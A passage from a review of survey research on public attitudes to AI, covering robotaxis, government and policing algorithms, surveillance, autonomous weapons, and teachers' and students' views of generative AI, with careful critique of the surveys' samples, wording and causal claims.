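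Age had no significant pooled relationship with attitudes, intentions or willingness, but American polls show a clear age difference. Marist Poll (2025) surveyed 1,542 adults in July 2025 and found that 13% of those under 30 were "not likely at all" to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 51% of those aged 60 and over. The pooled result could be right for the studies it covers, but it is weak evidence that age makes no difference in the population, because academic samples often contain few older people and opposite results in different studies cancel out.

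The largest of these meta-analyses, *User acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2025), pooled 107 studies and included interviews with 20 people. Usefulness and trust still mattered, but ease of use and perceived behavioural control had only weak effects. This is consistent with Kaye and colleagues, because a correlation can be statistically significant but small. Ease of use may also matter more for a Level 3 car, which can require the driver to take over.

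Chen and colleagues found that other factors the standard model leaves out had a strong influence, including fear of losing autonomy and personal control. Someone who feels able to use a driverless car may still dislike having no say in how it overtakes a lorry, and a scale that measures only perceived ability would miss that. People were also influenced by what they learned from others.

Two other meta-analyses broadly agree. *What drives people to use automated vehicles?* combined 36 studies and ranked trust first, then usefulness and perceived risk, and ease of use last. Gopinath and Narayanamurthy pooled 65 studies with 37,076 participants and also found that usefulness and trust were important, along with safety, enjoyment and social influence. Like the health care reviews, these four meta-analyses probably include some of the same studies.

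These findings don't show that raising trust would make people use self-driving cars. Most of the studies measured trust and intention to use the cars with the same questionnaire, so nobody can tell which came first. People may call a self-driving car trustworthy because they already want one, and general enthusiasm for technology could raise both scores. Some of the questions also overlap, since agreeing that a car would be useful to you is nearly the same as agreeing that you would use it. To establish a cause, researchers would have to raise trust in a randomly chosen group and see whether its members then used the cars more than others did.

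### Attitudes before robotaxis were widely available

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Majority of world's population feel self-driving cars are unsafe* reports on the widest survey of attitudes to self-driving cars, a 2021 poll of 125,000 people in 121 countries. In every country, more people would have felt unsafe than safe in a car without a human driver. Overall, 65% would not have felt safe and 27% would have, according to Hope (2022), in *Survey Reveals Differing Attitudes Toward Driverless Tech*.

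European drivers were less negative, possibly because they could choose a middle answer. *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (Tennant, Stares and Howard, 2019) reports a survey of 11,827 drivers in 11 countries, carried out in the summer of 2016 with funding from the tyre company Goodyear. It found that 44% were uncomfortable with using a driverless car and 26% were comfortable. Slightly fewer, 41%, were uncomfortable with driving alongside one, and 29% were comfortable. A later publication by Tennant covered the United States, the United Kingdom and ten EU countries. According to Biały and colleagues, about half of its respondents were uncomfortable either riding in the cars or driving next to them, and about 30% were comfortable. The main reasons for discomfort were reluctance to give up control and doubts about reliability.

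The number of answer options affects how much discomfort a survey finds. In a similar survey in 2015, Tennant and colleagues offered four options, none of them neutral, and 57% of drivers outside the UK were uncomfortable with using a driverless car. In 2016 they offered seven options, and 43% were uncomfortable while 20% chose the middle option. The comfortable share also fell slightly, from 30% to 27%, so the lower discomfort doesn't show that drivers had become more favourable to the idea.

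Some of the resistance to self-driving cars was unrelated to safety, so a lower crash rate wouldn't address it. In all 11 countries, people who enjoyed driving had less favourable views of the cars. In eight of them, so did people who saw driving as a matter of cooperating with others, for example by making eye contact or taking turns to merge.

In a 2018 survey in Dublin, a very large majority of respondents were worried about self-driving cars. When Cugurullo and Acheampong asked whether they would use one as soon as it became available, 39% leaned towards yes, 39% leaned towards no and 22% were neutral. Some of the willing respondents must also have been worried, so fear doesn't rule out adoption. The survey is best known for finding that people wanted to use the cars despite their fear, but the even split means this overstates their willingness.

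Cugurullo and Acheampong argue that people weigh their fears against the benefits they expect, and that the benefits were more numerous and mattered more. This is plausible, although the number of benefits partly depends on how many the questionnaire listed. A simpler reason the two answers can go together is that several of the fears were about cyclists and pedestrians, and a person can worry about what a car might do to a cyclist while expecting to be comfortable inside it. The sample was also young, with 44% aged 18 to 24, compared with 13% of Dublin's population, though the researchers found similar intentions across age groups.

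### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis have not yet made Americans keen on driverless cars. In Pew's February 2026 survey of US adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,002 adults in August 2025, and 74% had little or no trust in driverless taxis. In October 2025, Gallup asked about owning or leasing a driverless car, and the Miami Herald published the results in *Gallup*.

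| Poll of US adults | Question | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marist Poll, July 2025 | Likely to try a self-driving taxi? | 45 | 56 |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Would trust a driverless taxi? | 22 | 74 |
| Bishop, February 2026 | Comfortable riding in a driverless car? | 23 | 71 |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Would want to ride in one? | 32 | 55 |

The favourable share is twice as high in the first row as in the second, probably because trying something once takes less confidence than trusting it. Even fewer people expect to commit to a driverless car, with only 19% telling Gallup they were likely to own or lease one. If cost and convenience were equal, 78% of YouGov's respondents in August 2025 would choose a taxi with a human driver and 9% would choose a driverless one.

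People increasingly expect driverless cars to become common, but many don't want them nearby. Gizmodo's *Most Americans believe driverless cars are coming for everyone else* reports that 31% of Gallup's respondents thought driverless cars would be in common use within five years, up from 19% in 2018. In May 2026, 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town and 31% were in favour, while 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars.

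In a survey of over 1,000 drivers in Britain, 54% said they would not use a fully self-driving car, and 73% said they would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems (Huseyin, 2025, *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*).

In a July 2025 Marist poll in the United States, 58% of men and 31% of women said they were likely to take a self-driving taxi. Party makes less difference than earlier research suggested. A 2020 study by Peng, which Biały and colleagues review, found that liberals were more likely than conservatives to support self-driving cars. But in a May 2026 YouGov poll, 31% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans were enthusiastic about the development of these cars, a difference well within the margin of error.

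### People who have taken a ride

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 5% of adults had ridden in a driverless car. Among these riders, 40% felt extremely or very comfortable about travelling in one, while the figure for people who had never tried it was 5%. This gap is too wide to be due to chance, even though the sample included only about 250 riders.

Pew's figures imply that about 30% of the people who were extremely or very comfortable with driverless cars had been in one, compared with about 3% of everyone else. Riders choose to ride, so this difference doesn't show that riding makes people more comfortable. If enthusiasts seek out the cars and nervous people avoid them, self-selection could produce much of the difference even if riding changed no one's mind.

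Access to robotaxis also depends on where people live. LAist points out that Waymo doesn't serve most of Los Angeles County, and robotaxis don't operate in much of the country. Residents of big cities, who are more likely to have access, are also keener to ride. Marist found that 31% of them were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 3% of people in small towns.

Comparing whole regions avoids part of the problem, since hardly anyone chooses where to live based on robotaxis. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 22% of people in the West, which includes San Francisco and Los Angeles, were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast. Seeing the cars every day without incident may have made people in the West less worried. However, the regions differ in many other ways, and the poll included only 200 to 250 people from each.

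Not everyone who is familiar with self-driving cars wants to ride in them. In August 2026, the Colorado Polling Institute surveyed 400 likely voters in Denver, where Waymo was preparing to open to the public. Axios reported that 10% had ridden in a driverless taxi, 32% were likely to and 58% were unlikely to. Axios describes the 58% as a share of those who hadn't ridden, but the three figures add up to 100%, so they probably refer to all the voters surveyed. If so, about 64% of those who hadn't ridden were unlikely to.

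Earlier studies also found that people with some experience of automated vehicles were more accepting of them, but most of these studies have the same weakness, and their findings may not apply to robotaxis. Dichabeng, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, notes that acceptance research has concentrated on slow, fixed-route shuttles with a staff member on board. Kaye and colleagues called for studies of how people feel after trying automated cars on test tracks or open roads. The most convincing study would offer free rides to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and later compare the attitudes of the two halves, including those who were offered rides but didn't take them.

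Thinking about the subject can shift opinion a little. Tennant and colleagues repeated their question about comfort at the end of their 2016 questionnaire. Of the drivers who gave an opinion both times, 26% had become more comfortable with using a driverless car and 13% less comfortable. A study of real rides would therefore need a comparison group that answers the same questions without taking a ride, or researchers could mistake this small effect for an effect of the ride.

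### Bias in the acceptance surveys

The academic literature probably overstates public acceptance of self-driving vehicles. *Empirical evidence of bias in public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* reviews 91 peer-reviewed surveys and reports findings on who took part, what researchers asked and how they presented the results.

Only 10% of the studies included people with disabilities, and 20% included racial minorities. The lack of people with disabilities is especially a problem because one of the main arguments for self-driving vehicles is that they would help people who can't drive get around. A blind person might value a driverless car far more than the average respondent does, while a wheelchair user might wonder who would help them in and out. Surveys that leave out people with disabilities can't show how common these views are.

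Half of the studies did not publish their questionnaires, so readers can't check the wording. The reviewers judged most of the published questionnaires to be biased because of at least one of three faults: leading questions, missing questions or suggestive information.

The reviewers also found that the title and abstract were more positive in tone than the results in 72% of the studies. The Dublin paper, which may or may not be one of the 91, has a similar mismatch. Its abstract describes people as willing to adopt self-driving cars "as soon as possible", but only 39% of respondents leaned that way.

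These faults affect some findings more than others. If a flattering introduction raises everyone's answers by half a point, the average will be too high, but the correlation between trust and intention will stay the same. The meta-analyses may therefore be more reliable about which factors correlate with acceptance than the individual studies are about how high acceptance is. Leaving out whole groups of people can distort both averages and correlations.

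Tennant and colleagues had noticed similar problems in a review of 58 surveys published between 2014 and January 2018. Of the 28 academic surveys, 25 recruited people online, some through mailing lists or by asking participants to pass on the link. Researchers also have to explain what a self-driving car is, because people may otherwise picture anything from a car that parks itself to one without a steering wheel. But the explanation can sway the answers. One team, for example, showed respondents a video of Google's car that promoted the technology.

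Surveys with better samples were, if anything, more negative. The European Commission's Eurobarometer survey used face-to-face interviews with randomly selected people in December 2014. Outside the UK, 61% of respondents were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving car and 21% were comfortable.

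## Government decisions, policing and weapons

People can't opt out of a parole decision or a police camera the way they can avoid a driverless taxi, so surveys about government use of AI mostly measure what people would allow rather than what they would choose for themselves. The answers vary widely with the purpose, even when the technology is the same.

### Public services

Most research on AI in online government services is about chatbots. *From E-Government to AI E-Government* (Savveli, Rigou and Balaskas, 2025) systematically reviews 30 studies of citizens' attitudes to such services, published between January 2019 and mid-April 2025. The studies mostly measured whether people intended to use a service or were satisfied with it. People were more favourable if they found the service useful and easy to use, trusted it and saw little risk in it. Their main concerns were privacy and awkward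 interfaces.

The review covers only services that governments deliver online, so it provides little evidence about attitudes to AI in courts or policing. It also mainly covers tools that people can choose to use. People who dislike a tax office's chatbot may be able to phone instead, but they can't opt out of software that wrongly flags them for benefit fraud. A strong intention to use government chatbots is therefore weak evidence that people accept automated decisions about themselves. Only 13 of the 30 studies published their full questionnaires.

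Trust in a chatbot also depends on the subject. In a Japanese experiment by Aoki (2020), which Biały and colleagues review, people trusted a government chatbot significantly less to help parents than to answer questions about sorting waste. This may be because local rules settle most questions about waste and a wrong answer does little harm, while advice about children often depends on the family and could hurt someone if it is wrong. Or the Japanese public may not want machines involved in bringing up children. That would fit an earlier Japanese survey, from 2015 and 2016, in which people generally rejected using machines in child-rearing but supported using them in disaster prevention, which is neither simple nor low-risk.

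*License to build* (Parker, 2025) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's research on British attitudes to AI in public services, including four surveys of about 16,000 people in total. Between two rounds of the institute's main survey, concern about uses such as assessing cancer risk or eligibility for welfare grew, while views of their benefits stayed about the same. In the later round, the most common concern about these two uses and about facial recognition in policing was overreliance on technology.

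Parker also reports that support for regulation increased from 62% in the 2023 survey to 72% in the 2025 survey, but the figures don't establish a rise because the questions were different. In 2023, 62% were in favour of laws that prohibit some uses of technology and guide all uses of AI. In 2025, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. A person could want a law and still feel uncomfortable with AI.

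### Human and automated decisions

In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) used a German experiment to compare how legitimate people find AI and human decision-makers, which questions about AI alone can't show. They measured three kinds of legitimacy: whether citizens have a say in decisions, whether the process is sound and whether the results are good. According to Biały and colleagues, people considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers overall. They saw it as more legitimate when it supported humans than when it replaced them, and consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

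Better performance might not overcome this objection, because voters can't remove an algorithm as they can a politician. Even a program that always picked the best policy would lack democratic authority. The objection applies less to medicine, where most patients mainly want a correct diagnosis.

For more routine decisions, accuracy may matter more. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, wrote scenarios about predictive policing (forecasting crime to decide where to send officers), school admissions and assigning refugees to places. Each decision came in four versions:

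- a human decided without a computer
- a computer made predictions and humans were heavily involved
- a computer made predictions and humans were slightly involved
- a computer decided alone

People strongly preferred a computer with heavy human involvement and considered full automation less fair. They didn't care much whether a human did all the work or a computer did most of it. They seemed to want human control because they thought it made decisions more accurate. If this is the main reason, good evidence that officials make a program's decisions worse should weaken the preference, at least among people who believe it.

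The broadest review of this research, *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022), covers 58 studies, almost all from Western democracies. An earlier version (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) covered 39 studies and describes 14 that compared the fairness of human and automated decisions. Their results conflict. In one survey, 54% of people thought AI would make the fairer decision and 33% thought a human would. People also rated algorithms as fairer in a study of university admissions. But in several studies of criminal justice and hiring, people rated humans as fairer, mainly because they believed algorithms ignore context and anything that is hard to put into numbers. Other studies found no significant difference.

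Findings differ partly because studies ask about different kinds of decision. Nagtegaal (2021) found that people considered humans fairer at complex tasks and algorithms fairer at simple ones, where they worried about human bias. Araujo and colleagues (2020) found that people considered algorithms fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice. Both findings can be true, because a simple decision can have a large impact. For example, checking whether someone's income is below the limit for a benefit is easy, but a mistake could leave that person unable to pay the rent.

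Differences in measurement may explain some of the remaining variation in findings. Starke and colleagues found no validated questionnaire for the perceived fairness of automated decisions. Of the 39 studies they reviewed, seven used a single question and 16 adapted scales designed for human decisions. On one scale, people who rate an algorithm unfair may only mean that it is impersonal, while on another they may mean that it discriminates.

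Evidence is mixed on whether explanations make automated decisions more acceptable, as governments often hope. In one study in the 2021 review, explanations made an algorithm seem fairer when they showed that it had treated everyone equally, and less fair when they revealed an uneven result. In a 2024 German study that Biały and colleagues review, more detailed explanations improved perceived fairness but didn't make people more willing to use the system again. In a 2023 Belgian experiment, general information about the ethics of government AI projects had little effect on trust or support, and people's existing views of privacy and government mattered more.

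### Parole and judges

In 2018, 56% of Americans told Pew that it was unacceptable to use a computer program to assess the risk posed by people up for parole, and 42% found it acceptable. Opposition was about the same as for screening résumés and lower than for a personal finance score based on many kinds of consumer data (68%). A parole decision usually affects someone's life much more than a finance score does, so the stakes alone can't explain the pattern. Perhaps people are more critical of systems that could be used on them, and few expect to come before a parole board.

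In the same survey, 58% thought computer programs would always reflect some human bias, while 40% thought it was possible to design one without bias. There are good grounds for this concern, since COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict reoffending, gave disproportionately high risk scores to black defendants.

In an American study that Biały and colleagues review, Kim and Peng (2024) found that people generally preferred human judges to AI ones, but that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. In an experiment on policing that Starke and colleagues review, black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when they felt that the human decision-makers did not represent their group. These respondents may have rated automation as fairer because they expected worse from the humans, rather than because they had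 any particular faith in software.

People also disagree about what a fair risk score would be, and some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible. One definition, demographic parity, requires a program to flag the same share of each group as high-risk. Suppose two groups have 100 prisoners each, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would reoffend if released. A program that made no mistakes would flag 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, which would violate demographic parity. Flagging 35 people in each group would satisfy it, but the program would then miss at least 15 reoffenders in the first group and wrongly flag at least 15 people in the second.

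Despite this drawback, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) found that demographic parity was the definition of fairness that best matched most people's choices about predictions of crime and skin cancer. Their respondents gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality when the stakes were high. In an experiment by Harrison and colleagues (2020), people preferred a program that wrongly flagged the same share of harmless people in each group to one that was equally accurate for each group. People may therefore object more to wrongly keeping someone in prison than to wrongly releasing someone, even though a measure of accuracy counts both errors equally.

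Some objections weaken when people learn about the consequences. Respondents in a study by Nyarko and colleagues (2020) were generally against including race or gender in a program that assesses defendants before trial, but support increased substantially when they were told that this could lead to better outcomes for minorities. In a 2020 American study cited by Biały and colleagues, people also rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, even if it was described as biased against certain groups. Most surveys ask people who have never been up for parole, so their answers may be quite different from those of prisoners.

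### Surveillance

Facial recognition software compares a face with stored images, for example to unlock a phone or search a crowd. In a 2019 online survey, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel found that acceptance of the technology was 67% in China, 50% in the United States, 48% in the United Kingdom and 38% in Germany. According to Biały and colleagues, expecting better security predicted acceptance particularly strongly in all four countries. People who expected more efficiency and convenience were also more accepting, though convenience made no difference in Germany. These expectations explained acceptance better than demographics or experience with technology did.

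The gap between China and Germany is too large to dismiss, but it may not be exact. The survey was online only, and some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government uses widely. The figures are also seven years old. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's more recent survey, from late 2024, most people in the UK saw a benefit in police use of facial recognition. This doesn't show that acceptance has risen from 48%, since people can see a benefit in police use and still oppose it.

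The clearest evidence about purpose comes from an American study by Boudreaux and colleagues (2024), which asked about several uses of the same surveillance technologies. The table gives the results that Biały and colleagues report:

| Technology | Government use | Support (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment software | Emergencies such as hurricanes | More than 80 |
| Risk assessment software | Whether someone may commit a violent crime | Less than 45 |
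| Risk assessment software | Whether someone may violate immigration law | 36 |
| Number plate readers | Tracking the car of someone suspected of a crime | Almost 80 |
| Number plate readers | Identifying the owners of cars at polling places | Less than 30 |
| Phone location tracking | Following someone who appears likely to commit a crime | Almost 70 |
| Phone location tracking | Following people at protests, public events or polling places | Less than 50, with more people opposed than in favour |

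People may think software is better at predicting what a hurricane will do than what a person will do. The two kinds of prediction also lead to different actions. A forecast of danger in an emergency usually brings help, and if it is wrong, the government wastes some money or sends help to the wrong place. A wrong prediction about immigration could get an innocent person detained.

Almost 70% of respondents supported tracking the phone of someone who appears likely to commit a crime, but less than 45% supported software that assesses whether someone may commit a violent one. This looks inconsistent, because the government must decide who is likely to commit a crime before it can track them. Respondents may have imagined that a detective already had good reasons to suspect the person being tracked, whereas the software itself would be the source of suspicion. If so, people are more willing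 to accept technology for following up a human judgement than for replacing it.

Attitudes may differ between purposes partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone who thinks immigration enforcement is too harsh will probably oppose anything that makes it more effective, including a larger staff. Almost any method of recording who attends protests or votes could intimidate people. To separate views of the technology from views of the purpose, a survey would need to ask a comparable group about officials doing the same job without software.

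A representative American survey from 2020 also suggests that people consider who is being watched. People who watched more television and more crime programmes were more supportive of police use of facial recognition. Fox News viewers were more likely to support using it to monitor protests. Many of the large American protests that year were against racism in policing, and Fox News has a mostly conservative audience, so its viewers may have expected the cameras to be pointed at other people.

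People can also approve of particular uses without trusting the government. Fewer than a quarter of participants in the study by Boudreaux and colleagues trusted the government's use of facial recognition. Participants considered security, accuracy and privacy the most important factors in judging it, and convenience the least. Parker reports that people's comfort in Britain with technologies that identify them by their faces or bodies varied with the technologies' purpose and the rules that applied, and that bad experiences with the police could affect their views.

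### Opposition to autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, or "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. With a remotely operated weapon, such as an ordinary military drone, a human operator decides when to fire. Early surveys found that most people opposed autonomous weapons. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found that a majority of Americans were against them. Military personnel, veterans and military families were more strongly opposed than the general public. Opposition was highest among active duty troops, even though they have the most to gain from machines that take risks in their place.

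In a global online poll by the Open Roboethics initiative in 2015, 67% of respondents thought there should be an international ban on all lethal autonomous weapons, and 85% thought nobody should use them to attack. Most (71%) would rather their country used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones if it went to war, and 60% would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon. People who answer an online poll by a robot ethics group are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the exact percentages don't reliably describe world opinion.

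The same year, Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, tested whether Americans' opposition depended on how he described the weapons. According to Biały and colleagues, 41% supported autonomous weapons when he described them as meant for attack and no more effective than the alternatives. Support was 61% when he described them as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives. It also rose if other countries or violent groups were developing such weapons. The two descriptions differ in both the weapons' purpose and their effectiveness, so the gap doesn't show which mattered more.

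The experiment led to a public disagreement about what such surveys can prove. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, had argued that killer robots would violate the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. Horowitz argued in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that it was too early to claim this on the basis of public opposition, because opinion was still easy to change. Carpenter had criticised his method in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). In a reply to Horowitz, she objected that his questions couldn't measure conscience because they made people think only about short-term military necessity and ignore harm to civilians.

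Horowitz's convenience sample, like Carpenter's respondents, opposed autonomous weapons when he gave no such context. Carpenter's survey is the better guide to what people think before anyone tries to persuade them, while Horowitz's better indicates how they might respond when a government argues that it needs these weapons. But opponents of the weapons would also make their case, and Horowitz didn't test a description in which the weapons performed worse than others, which he strongly suspected would increase opposition. His results therefore show that support can rise under favourable conditions, but not how far it could fall under unfavourable ones.

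*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), an experiment with 999 Americans, distinguishes three objections to autonomous weapons: they are prone to accidents, nobody can hold a machine responsible for hitting the wrong target, and letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. Better technology could overcome the objection about accidents, but not the one about dignity.

Concern about mistakes has also been found outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentifying targets affected support in a similar way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Earlier American experiments had often used terrorists as the target, so this result makes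 it less likely that their choice of enemy inflated support. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries.

The preference for human control may not be universal. In a 2024 online survey in Japan by Arai and Matsumoto, people showed no significant preference for remotely controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. They cared more about protecting civilians than about protecting soldiers, and were somewhat more favourable to using autonomous weapons to defend their own country. Biały and colleagues suggest that human oversight may matter less to the public than researchers had assumed. One survey in one country is limited evidence for that conclusion, especially since another Japanese study, from 2022, found high anxiety about combining AI with weapons.

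### Military AI in 2026

The largest recent study covers a wider range of military uses. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 internet users in nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The table shows the average ratings for three of the uses in eight of the countries:

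| Country | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
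| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

China, the ninth country, had the highest average across all six uses, at 5.39. The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country, but its average was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. The difference between the average ratings for analysing images and destroying enemy units was more than three times as large in the UK and Germany as in Taiwan. Taiwan faces a direct threat from a much larger neighbour, which may make people there less willing to rule out a weapon.

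Many people gave no rating. For example, about a third of respondents in France and about a quarter in Germany and the UK did not rate the autonomous weapon. The averages therefore leave out many people who had no firm opinion or didn't feel able to judge.

The same respondents agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement on a seven-point scale was 6.17 in Germany, 6.13 in the UK and 6.05 in the United States. But German respondents gave a weapon that destroys enemy units by itself an average rating of 4.15, when the rating would be close to 1 if people applied this principle strictly.

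The wording probably explains part of this. The question described a "defence system" and didn't mention killing, so some people may have pictured it shooting down drones. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an attacking weapon would have met more opposition on principle. It is also easier to agree with a principle when nothing is at stake than to apply it when the alternative might be losing a battle. Horowitz's experiment is consistent with this. Surveys that ask only about the principle will therefore tend to overstate how much the public would resist a particular weapon.

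Jungherr and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of support across the six uses was the belief that AI benefits society. Other things being equal, each extra point on this belief went with 0.45 points more support for military AI. The next strongest predictor was a general willingness to use military force, at 0.17 points. Opposition on principle to lethal autonomous weapons was almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined, though it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon.

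Horowitz argued in 2016 that a person may oppose autonomous weapons because they are weapons and not because they are autonomous. The role of general attitudes to military force supports this point. Biały and colleagues report that in the SPAAI survey, 41% saw autonomous weapons as beneficial and 71% were concerned about them, so at least 12% held both views. Concern was more common among more educated people (80%) than among those without qualifications (64%). Without a similar question about ordinary weapons, these results can't show how much of this concern is about AI.

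In the 2026 survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it. They cite *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), a study of 2,500 Americans, as part of the research linking competition with other countries to support for AI weapons. Another explanation is that some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. This would also help explain why people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive, when the researchers had expected the opposite.

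The survey ended two days before the Washington Post reported that Anthropic's AI tool Claude was central to the US military campaign in Iran. Reports of civilian casualties in the campaign also raised concerns about relying on algorithms in combat. Most respondents answered before these events were widely known. Information about misidentified targets affected support in all four countries that Rosendorf and colleagues studied, so a survey after the news might have found less approval, particularly for using AI to identify targets for air strikes.

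## Education and generative AI

Surveys about AI in education mostly ask people who use the technology, unlike surveys about policing and weapons, which mostly ask people who will never operate it. Most of the education papers that Biały and colleagues reviewed cover teachers and students, and only a few cover the wider public. Teachers and students know classrooms best, but they save time by using AI, so their views may differ from those of parents and taxpayers, who mainly see the results. Much of the newer research is about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other material on request.

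### Teachers

The largest survey of teachers comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In its 2023–2024 round, 278,383 teachers in 55 countries and territories gave their views on AI. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) summarises the answers in two scores. One averages agreement with five statements about benefits, such as help with lesson plans, and the other averages agreement with five about risks, such as students passing off other people's work as their own. The samples represent lower secondary teachers in each country, and in some countries primary and upper secondary teachers too.

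Teachers in Vietnam, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan saw large benefits and low risks. Those in the United States, Australia and New Zealand saw relatively large benefits but also large risks, while those in France and most Nordic countries saw high risks and smaller benefits. Asking only whether AI does more good than harm could easily have hidden the difference between Australian and French teachers. The scores exclude "I don't know" answers, so they don't reflect teachers who had no opinion.

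To find out why individual teachers differ, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2024), in *What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, surveyed 508 school teachers between November 2022 and June 2023. The table gives their average scores on scales from 1 to 5:

| Country | Teachers | Perceived benefits | Concerns | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 41 | 4.02 | 2.91 | 3.69 |
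| Israel | 99 | 3.97 | 3.14 | 3.71 |
| Japan | 87 | 3.61 | 3.06 | 3.35 |
| Sweden | 111 | 3.77 | 3.33 | 3.21 |
| Norway | 102 | 3.56 | 3.68 | 2.98 |
| United States | 68 | 3.43 | 3.66 | 2.93 |

Teachers rated how much they knew about AI in education and how confident they were in discussing it. Among otherwise similar teachers, each extra point on this five-point measure was associated with 0.18 points more perceived benefit and 0.13 points less concern. Teachers also took a test of understanding in which they picked the best descriptions of AI. They gained a point for choosing "an algorithm for making decisions based on big data", for example, and lost one for choosing "autonomous robots". Better understanding was also associated with more perceived benefit and less concern, but the differences were smaller.

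Confident and well-informed teachers also trusted AI more, but this link nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for perceived benefits and concerns. These teachers probably trust AI more because they expect more benefit and less harm from it. Knowledge may not be the cause, since teachers who already like AI have more reason to learn about it. In an earlier study that Viberg and colleagues cite, teachers became more willing to use AI after a training programme. However, the programme was meant to increase trust, so it may have persuaded them by presenting AI favourably as well as by informing them.

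The study of 508 teachers found no significant differences by age, gender or level of education, but it could have missed small ones. For example, its results are compatible with women rating the benefits 0.2 points higher than men. Nearly all the teachers had a degree, so the study couldn't compare graduates with non-graduates.

The six-country study recruited teachers through head teachers, mailing lists and professional networks, and all the Americans came from one school district in New York State, so its country averages are unreliable. American teachers saw the least benefit of the six groups, well below the Swedes, whereas in the OECD survey Americans saw relatively large benefits and Swedes saw smaller ones. The six-country study is more useful for comparing individual teachers than countries.

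American teachers use AI widely but worry about its effect on students. Edtech Insiders' *Teacher optimism on AI is dropping* reports on a nationally representative NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 teachers. Sixty percent used AI, but 54% said it made critical thinking harder for students to develop, 55% saw it as mostly a shortcut for students, and nearly six in ten said it was eroding trust between students and teachers.

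The figures allow for as few as 14% of teachers both using AI and thinking it hinders critical thinking, so they don't establish Edtech Insiders' claim that the critics are heavy users. The real share is probably larger, and these teachers wouldn't be contradicting themselves. A lesson plan can be just as useful if AI wrote it, but a student who hands in an AI-written essay misses the practice the essay was for.

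### Students

Students are generally more positive than their teachers about generative AI, according to *A Systematic Review of User Attitudes Toward GenAI* (2025), which covers 243 studies, about half of them on education. Teachers worry more about inaccurate content, cheating, bias, and whether generative AI helps students learn. This pattern varies somewhat between studies.

In the winter of 2024/25, 25% of students in Germany used AI daily and another 40% at least weekly, according to a survey of 23,288 students at German and Austrian universities by CHE, a German centre for higher education research. Only one in 16 had never used it in their studies. High use does not necessarily mean that students view AI favourably, as some may use it mainly because they feel they would otherwise fall behind.

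Trying a chatbot can change how students see it. Biały and colleagues describe a 2024 study of American engineering undergraduates who used ChatGPT for an essay. ChatGPT didn't make writing easier, but afterwards the students saw it less as a way to cheat and more as a collaborator that needs human supervision. They still worried about its accuracy and would accept its help with grading only under an instructor's supervision.

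Students are more wary of AI that evaluates them. *Responsible Academic Performance Prediction (RAPP)*, by Conrad, Marcinkowski and colleagues, reports on a project at the University of Düsseldorf that ended in February 2024. The project developed software to predict students' results, for instance to identify likely dropouts, and studied what people thought of such software. One of its surveys compared 751 students with a representative sample of 1,008 people in Germany.

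The students were more favourable than the public to AI in banking, health care, transport and several other areas. But they expected significantly more harm from performance prediction, both to society and to themselves, and more discrimination. They may find the harm easier to imagine because the predictions would be about them. When both groups rated the overall risk on a scale from minimal to unacceptable, the students' average was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

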